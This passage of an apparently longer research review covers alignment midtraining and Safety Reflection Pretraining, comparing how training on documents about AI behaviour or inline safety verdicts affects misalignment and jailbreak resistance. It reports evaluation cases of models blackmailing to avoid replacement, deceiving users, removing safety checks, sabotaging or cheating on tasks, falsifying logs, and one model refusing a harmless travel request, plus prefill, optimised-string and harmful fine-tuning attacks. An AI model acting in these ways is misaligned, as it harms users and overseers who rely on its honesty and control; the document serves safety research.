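Tice and colleagues also used only small models and no reinforcement learning in the original study, and OpenAI tested whether these limitations mattered. Its researchers prepared three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one version on 230,000 of the aligned documents generated by Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. They gave the third version neither set.

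All three models then went through the same reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions whose answers a program can check. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar scores on tests of science and competitive programming, so differences in ability shouldn't distort the comparison.

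This training was meant to improve capabilities, not to misalign the models. In a later evaluation called "Emergent Misalignment", the researchers questioned the finished models and looked for harmful advice, false claims, insecure code and power-seeking, but they didn't fine-tune any of the models on insecure code or bad advice. The study can therefore show whether the documents' effect lasts through a large amount of unrelated training and reaches realistic situations, but not whether the documents protect against narrow fine-tuning.

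| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents better | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, with one win each | Both the same or better |
| Agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks | No clear difference on average | No clear difference on average |

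On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked as Tice and colleagues would have predicted, but the gaps were smaller than in their study. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are slightly less closely related to the documents. All three models also did much better than the ones Tice and colleagues had trained. A clear difference remained on the two-choice questions after reasoning training, so the researchers' claim in their introduction that the documents' effects tend to disappear after such training is too strong for those questions.

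The chat tests covered situations such as deceiving users, removing safety checks and blackmailing someone to avoid replacement. The model with aligned documents did better than the one with misaligned documents on blackmail, but worse on a set of difficult cases about human well-being, which is the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. On all seven tests, both models did at least as well as the model with no documents, and they did much better on those two.

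On the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AI systems helped about as much as aligned documents did. Without this control, the chat results would have looked like a success for alignment midtraining. The benefit may instead come from training on any text about AI alignment. OpenAI suggests that such text makes alignment failures more salient to the model, which might help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. On six of the seven chat tests, alignment improved during reasoning training, although nothing in that training directly rewarded it.

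The agentic tests gave each model chances to break rules secretly, underperform on purpose or cheat on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The aligned-document model did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs and worst on a test of checking long documents. The averages for the three models didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they come from a single run of each version. The researchers note that 340 million tokens may be too few and that adding the documents earlier in training might make their effect last longer. They also note that the documents might make a model better at noticing when someone is testing it, in which case some of the improvement on the chat tests would not be real. They still think other kinds of alignment midtraining could generalise better.

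### Training on principles

In May 2026, Anthropic reported much better results with a different kind of document. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on text about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, and on stories about AI systems that act accordingly. The stories weren't written around the test scenarios, and many show how a character reasons and handles difficult conversations. After this training and a small amount of ordinary chat training, the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65% to 19%.

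Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original blackmail resembles elasticity. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, so it taught the model little about how to act as an autonomous agent, and the model fell back on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining. On this view, training on better documents improves what the model falls back on.

To see whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The models trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout. This was an easier test than the other two because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Tice and colleagues had trained their models on bad advice, which worked against the earlier documents, and OpenAI had trained its models on unrelated skills. Kutasov and colleagues say they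 don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the one chat test on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly did better than its misaligned ones. But the misaligned documents also reduced blackmail compared with no documents. Anthropic reported a fall from 65% to 19% without a misaligned-document control, so the principles in the text may not explain the whole fall.

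Kutasov and colleagues converted each set of documents into conversations with the same content and trained separate models on the two formats, a comparison mostly missing from other work. The models trained on documents learned the constitution's contents better, but the difference on open-ended questions about values was small. So the document format seems to help more with knowledge than with dispositions.

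Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on another kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats cut the average misalignment rate on three agentic scenarios, including blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. The starting model and the set of scenarios differ from those in the 65% to 19% comparison, so the two results don't show which method is better. They do show that late training can greatly reduce misalignment with very little data, and that the effect can carry over from conversations to autonomous tasks.

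Baines and colleagues' stress test surveys other work on principles in midtraining and reports mixed results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on documents about its written specification and found that this can shape what the model infers from later alignment examples. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

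Baines and colleagues' experiments help explain the mixed results. The weakness they found in the charter-trained model in their invented shipping world also appeared in reverse. A model midtrained to maximise profit chose the most profitable option 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after fine-tuning on 164 examples that favoured the charter. This sensitivity to fine-tuning persisted in models of different sizes and with up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining.

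They also tested whether midtraining can fill gaps in later training. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on these documents. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Both improvements shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. This matters for alignment because developers most want midtraining to cover situations they can't demonstrate.

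The type of later training mattered too. Baines and colleagues trained another model in two ways on tasks where the charter and profit favoured the same choice. After supervised fine-tuning, the version midtrained on the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points, and both versions mostly chose profit. When the model could reason first, it often considered the charter and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew. Kutasov and colleagues had found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, but in the shipping world the model often recalled the charter after reinforcement learning without following it.

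## June 2026: safety judgments written into the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues and OpenAI used documents that describe how AI systems behave. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, the developer instead inserts a short verdict into the pretraining text every hundred words or so, on whether the passage just before it is safe. The model learns to predict these verdicts along with the rest of the text, so it also learns to judge text as it writes. A team at Tsinghua University introduced the method in *Beyond Safe Data* and tested it with both harmless and openly harmful fine-tuning. The team also invented a medical world to show that a model can learn to give harmful answers from safe text alone.

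### How the verdicts get into the text

The team calls the inserted verdicts reflections, and prepares the corpus as follows:

1. Split each document into sentences, then join neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words.
2. Run a small safety classifier on each segment. The team used a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.
3. After each segment, insert the classifier's verdict, which is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence.
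4. After an unsafe verdict, also insert the marker that ends a text.
5. Put the segments back together in their original order and pretrain on the result as usual.

Here is an invented page of local history, with segments much shorter than real ones.

| Text of the page | Inserted after it |
|---|---|
| "The sheep fair began in 1874 and soon drew buyers from three counties." | Safe |
| "In 1902 a farmer who had missed first prize swore to break the judge's legs." | Unsafe: violent, then the end marker |
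| "The fair still takes place every September." | Safe |

The third sentence stays in the corpus, so the model still learns what happened to the fair. It also learns from the end marker that a text stops after an unsafe verdict, so it should stop there too when it generates text.

In the conditional training of 2023, the label came before the text, so a developer could use it to request good text. A reflection is a judgment of what the model has just written, so it comes after the text. SafeLM's harmfulness tag also depends on the preceding text, but it needs a special decoder to have its full effect. A model trained with reflections writes them into its answers under ordinary decoding.

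The model will probably learn the classifier's mistakes as well. On a collection of safety benchmarks, the classifier correctly labelled 96.4% of the safe answers and 91.3% of the unsafe ones, but it mislabelled more than a third of the safe prompts as unsafe.

Post-training keeps the same format. The team leaves each prompt unchanged, begins the answer with a verdict on the prompt, and adds a verdict after each segment of the answer. A finished model that receives a harmful request can therefore stop before it starts to answer, or after any segment, each of which is at most 100 words long. The later stopping points are meant to help where ordinary safety training is shallow.

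The spacing of the reflections affected how well they protected the model. In a test with 360-million-parameter models, the team supplied the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attack succeeded 21.2% of the time with segments of up to 100 words, 39.4% with segments of up to 300, and 33.0% with 1,000-word segments. The trend isn't perfectly regular, but the densest reflections did best on every attack the team tried.

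### Harmful answers from safe facts

MedSafetyWorld, the invented medical world, has 10,000 compounds and 1,500 outcomes, some of which the team labels unsafe. The compounds have made-up names that sound like drugs, such as "carvoraidon." Some compounds produce an outcome on their own, and others only in pairs. A program writes these relations as sentences in two directions. Forward text goes from a compound to its outcome, and reverse text goes from an outcome to a compound that causes it.

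The team counts text about unsafe outcomes as harmful only if it is reverse text, which goes from an outcome to the drug that causes it. Somebody who asks which drug causes heart failure may want to hurt another person. Forward text, which goes from a drug to its outcome, counts as harmless because a patient may have good reason to ask whether a drug can damage the heart.

For each version of the corpus, the team trained a 135-million-parameter model from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens. Post-training then taught it to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones, after which all the models refused direct harmful requests. The table shows how often they gave a correct answer to a harmful question under two kinds of attack. All four corpora kept the text about safe outcomes in both directions.

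| Corpus | Forward text about unsafe outcomes | Reverse text about unsafe outcomes | Start of answer supplied | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Kept | Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | Removed | Removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Rewritten | Kept | Rewritten as a danger | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Filtered, with reflections | Kept | Removed | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered corpus includes the statement that drug B leads to heart failure, but not the reverse, that heart failure can come from drug B. For safe outcomes it includes both directions, such as "drug A leads to lower blood pressure" and "lower blood pressure can come from drug A". From thousands of these pairs, the model learns to reverse statements of cause and effect. It can then infer that heart failure can come from drug B, although every sentence in its training data was harmless by the team's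 definition.

The 43.2% is too high to come from guessing. The world has 20,000 relations in which one compound causes one outcome, or about 13 compounds per outcome, so a model that named one of the 10,000 compounds at random would be right roughly 0.1% of the time. The filtered model must already have learned many of the answers, and refusal training had only kept it from giving them.

The effect may be weaker in ordinary text, because this corpus is unusually repetitive. Each of the 20,000 relations appears in 1,400 different wordings, and other sentences mention a compound and its outcome together without saying that one causes the other. Few facts on the web are repeated that often, so they may be harder for a model trained on web text to reverse.

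Strict filtering kept the attacks from working by leaving out the necessary facts, much as O'Brien and colleagues had done with one scientific subject. It also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because these can need the same facts, as when a patient asks about a dangerous side effect. The model with reflections kept those facts and scored 75.0%.

Rewriting did worst in MedSafetyWorld, but this is compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that rewritten pages made SafeLM safer. A harmful answer in MedSafetyWorld requires one particular fact, and a rewritten sentence that warns about heart failure but still links it to drug B supplies that fact in the order the attacker wants. SafeLM was mostly tested on requests that a model could at least attempt from general knowledge, so its inclination to answer mattered more. MedSafetyWorld is therefore good evidence that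 cleaning a corpus can leave harmful knowledge intact, but weaker evidence about which method best changes a model's disposition.

According to an earlier version of the paper, the team got the 2.2% result by mixing some of the model's original post-training data into the fine-tuning data. If the filtered and rewritten models were fine-tuned without such data, that difference could account for part of the gap.

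The paper also describes the benign fine-tuning data inconsistently. One appendix describes reverse questions about safe outcomes, and another describes forward questions about pairs of compounds. The difference matters because reverse questions would train the skill needed to answer the harmful questions, while forward questions would weaken refusals only as a side effect.

### The 1.7-billion-parameter models

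In the main experiments, the team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and then fine-tuned them on conversations from the public dataset Tulu 3. The training data for one model included reflections in both stages. An ordinary model went through the same two stages without reflections, and its post-training data included two standard sets of safety examples. The third model was the released SafeLM, which has the same size and architecture but was pretrained on six times as much data.

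In the earlier version, the team says it also trained the ordinary model on examples of recovering after an answer has begun badly, the remedy for shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024. The baseline is therefore fair in one respect, since the ordinary model had somewhat better safety training than the chat models of 2023.

All three models refused nearly all direct harmful requests. They differed when the team supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. In the earlier version, this attack succeeded 65.2% of the time against the ordinary model, 60.9% against SafeLM and 6.4% against the model trained on reflections. That model also resisted optimised strings in the prompt much better than the other two.

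The scoring slightly favours reflections. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained no refusal phrase and no unsafe verdict, and a language model also judged it harmful. A model could therefore write a harmful sentence, label it unsafe, stop, and still pass. That is much better than completing the answer, but the user would already have seen the sentence unless the provider checks each segment before showing it. The current version of the paper reports refusals and harmful compliance separately, with GPT-5.4-mini as judge, and reflections still performed best on every attack of this kind.

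Reflections hardly changed general ability. The average score on six tests of knowledge and language was 46.8% with them and 47.6% without. SafeLM scored 51.7%, probably because of its larger corpus, but it was much worse at following detailed instructions and refused some harmless requests. For example, it refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate for the trip.

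### What pretraining adds to post-training

The team also trained models with reflections in only one of the two stages, to test whether reflections had to be in the pretraining corpus. The table gives success rates from the earlier version for the three main attacks that don't change a model's weights. The optimised strings come from two sets of requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench.

| Reflections in | Start of answer supplied | Optimised strings, DirectHarm4 | Optimised strings, AdvBench |
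|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 65.2% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Pretraining only | 57.6% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| Post-training only | 18.2% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Both stages | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the improvement came from including reflections in post-training. Adding them to pretraining as well lowered the first rate from 18.2% to 6.4%, but the other two rates were already low.

The pretraining-only model is a better test of durability. Before post-training, the base model with reflections gave harmful continuations to 2.9% of a set of unfinished texts, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary base model. After post-training without reflections, it lost most of this advantage and did worse than the ordinary model against optimised strings. This happened even though the post-training data included safety examples and wasn't meant to remove the habit of reflecting. Training on reflections over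 100 billion tokens did little for the finished model unless post-training used the same format.

Reflections in pretraining did help the model recognise harm. In a test of telling safe answers from unsafe ones, the model with reflections in both pretraining and post-training identified 87.6% of the unsafe answers, compared with 61.0% for the model with reflections only in post-training. It was slightly less accurate on safe answers, at 93.9% compared with 98.6%. It also correctly passed fewer safe prompts, 55.7% compared with 65.9%. Sam and colleagues had likewise found that early labels improved a model's internal separation of safe and unsafe text.

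Results on MedSafetyWorld were similar under benign fine-tuning. When some of the original post-training data was mixed into the fine-tuning data, the model with reflections only in post-training answered 33.0% of the harmful questions, while the model with reflections in both pretraining and post-training answered 2.2%. When the team put reflections into the fine-tuning data, the rates were 6.4% and zero. For real text, the current version of the paper reports that reflections added only in post-training faded quickly under harmful fine-tuning.

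These comparisons make it likely that training on reflections during pretraining helps. They don't show that it has to happen early, because the best model was trained on reflections in both stages, and so on far more of them. With segments of about 100 words, 100 billion tokens would contain several hundred million reflections. A matched comparison could add reflections to about 10 billion tokens of text and train one model on that text at the start of pretraining and another at the end. Both would then get identical post-training with reflections. If the second model did as well, developers wouldn't need to start early, and could add the habit to an existing base model with a tenth of the training.

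### What happens under fine-tuning

The earlier version of the paper has the fullest results on fine-tuning. For benign fine-tuning, the team trained each model on the GSM8K mathematics problems five times. For harmful fine-tuning, they trained it 20 times on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues collected in 2023, each paired with a harmful answer. They then tested the models on a different set of harmful requests.

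They ran each test in three ways. In the first, the model trained only on the customer's data. In the second, the provider mixed in 200 randomly chosen examples from the model's own post-training. In the third, the provider ran the customer's data through the pipeline and inserted reflections.

| Attack success rate after fine-tuning on | Mathematics alone | Mathematics, 200 examples mixed in | Mathematics, reflections inserted | Harmful data alone | Harmful data, 200 examples mixed in | Harmful data, reflections inserted |
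|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections before | 17.2% | 0.5% | 25.8% | 83.7% | 71.1% | 0.1% |
| Reflections in pretraining only | 20.0% | 1.3% | 8.6% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 0.0% |
| Reflections in post-training only | 60.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 85.0% | 71.0% | 0.0% |
| Reflections in both | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 80.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| SafeLM | 56.0% | 8.3% | 55.9% | 84.9% | 76.1% | 0.0% |

After fine-tuning on harmful data alone, every model ended between 80% and 85%, and SafeLM's 84.9% was no better than the ordinary model's 83.7%. Maini and colleagues' own experiments did not include this harmful fine-tuning test. The comparison isn't controlled, since SafeLM's post-training differed too, and 20 passes through 330 examples may have pushed all the models close to a ceiling.

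The mathematics results are odder. The model with reflections in both stages ended at 41.4%, more than twice the ordinary model's 17.2%. The model with reflections only in post-training ended at 60.1%, so reflections in pretraining seem to have slowed the loss. The gap of almost 19 points between the two models with reflections is the best sign in the study that pretraining with reflections makes the habit last. But post-training with reflections had apparently made the model more fragile. A plausible reason is that the model had learned to rely on the verdict at the start of its answer to refuse. The mathematics solutions had no verdicts, so the model stopped writing them and lost much of its protection.

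Inserting reflections into the harmful data brought every model close to zero, including the ordinary one, whose earlier training contained no reflections. The pipeline probably marked most of the attacker's examples as unsafe and ended them there, so the attack data became safety training. This is useful for a provider, but almost none of the effect comes from pretraining.

In the current version of the paper, the provider mixes some of the original safety data into the customer's data and controls the chat template, the fixed text around each turn that shows a model where the user stops and the assistant begins. The next table shows the results for the model with reflections in both stages when the team removed both measures.

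| Later training | With both measures | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 7% | 79.5% |

The 79.5% is close to the 80.5% in the earlier version, so the model itself seems no more resistant than before. Mixing in 200 examples left the earlier model at 68.3%. Unless another change in the experiment explains it, the fall to 7% must come mainly from the template or from a better choice of added data. The paper describes the template change only for the model with reflections. If the ordinary model and SafeLM went without it, the comparison overstates how much pretraining protects the model, because it includes protection the provider added during fine-tuning.

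The team tried to make the habit of writing reflections harder to forget by adding a hint of about 15 words to each one, saying what the next segment would be about. A model that relied on the hints to predict the text should have been more likely to keep writing reflections. The hints worked very well against prompt attacks, and attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer succeeded only 0.3% of the time. But resistance to hostile prompts poorly predicted resistance to fine-tuning, as fine-tuning on mathematics without reflections still raised the attack success rate on direct requests from zero to 33.5%.

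### Hosted and released models

The team designed its method for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune it through a service. Such a company can insert reflections into the customer's data, mix in its own examples and keep the template fixed, and customers cannot opt out. In this setting, a rate of 7% after harmful fine-tuning would be a substantial improvement on the roughly 80% that an unprotected model reaches.

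A company that lets customers fine-tune its model needs some protection beyond screening the data, since Qi and colleagues' obedience examples got past screening in 2023. Repairing the model after harmful fine-tuning is also hard because, according to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the company may not know which examples did the damage or whether the customer will fine-tune the same model again.

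It is much less clear that the company needs to change its pretraining. In the earlier version of the reflection experiments, mixing 200 examples into the mathematics data brought the ordinary model down to 0.5%, almost as low as the model with reflections in both stages. Inserting reflections into the harmful data worked equally well on both models. Other defences leave pretraining alone. SafeHold is one, and *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which keeps the model's final internal state on a harmful request close to that of the original aligned model. Lu, Sha and colleagues argue that an attacker who trains for long enough can get round constraints elsewhere in the network, because there are many other ways to change the weights. Their method used a single harmful request as the anchor and kept a measure of harmfulness below 10, while the model still did well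 on the customer's task. That score and the 7% come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the two methods. But a provider choosing between them would want to know what reflections add once the cheaper defence is in place.

For an openly released model, the relevant figures are those without the provider's measures. A hobbyist who downloads the weights and trains them on mathematics has no reason to add reflections, an attacker would want to leave them out, and either could change the template. Based on the team's results, the hobbyist would get a model that fulfils about a fifth of harmful requests, and the attacker would get one that fulfils about four fifths. The team acknowledges that the habit doesn't yet survive fine-tuning in any format, and names protection for open models as a goal for future work.

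Some post-training defences aim at this harder case. The method in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* strengthens a model before anyone else fine-tunes it and requires no access to the later data. During safety training, it makes the model's internal representations less sensitive to disturbance and makes the weights respond less to harmful examples. The paper is about fine-tuning services, so it doesn't establish that the protection would hold against someone who fully controls the training. Still, a defence of this kind stays in the weights when they leave the company.
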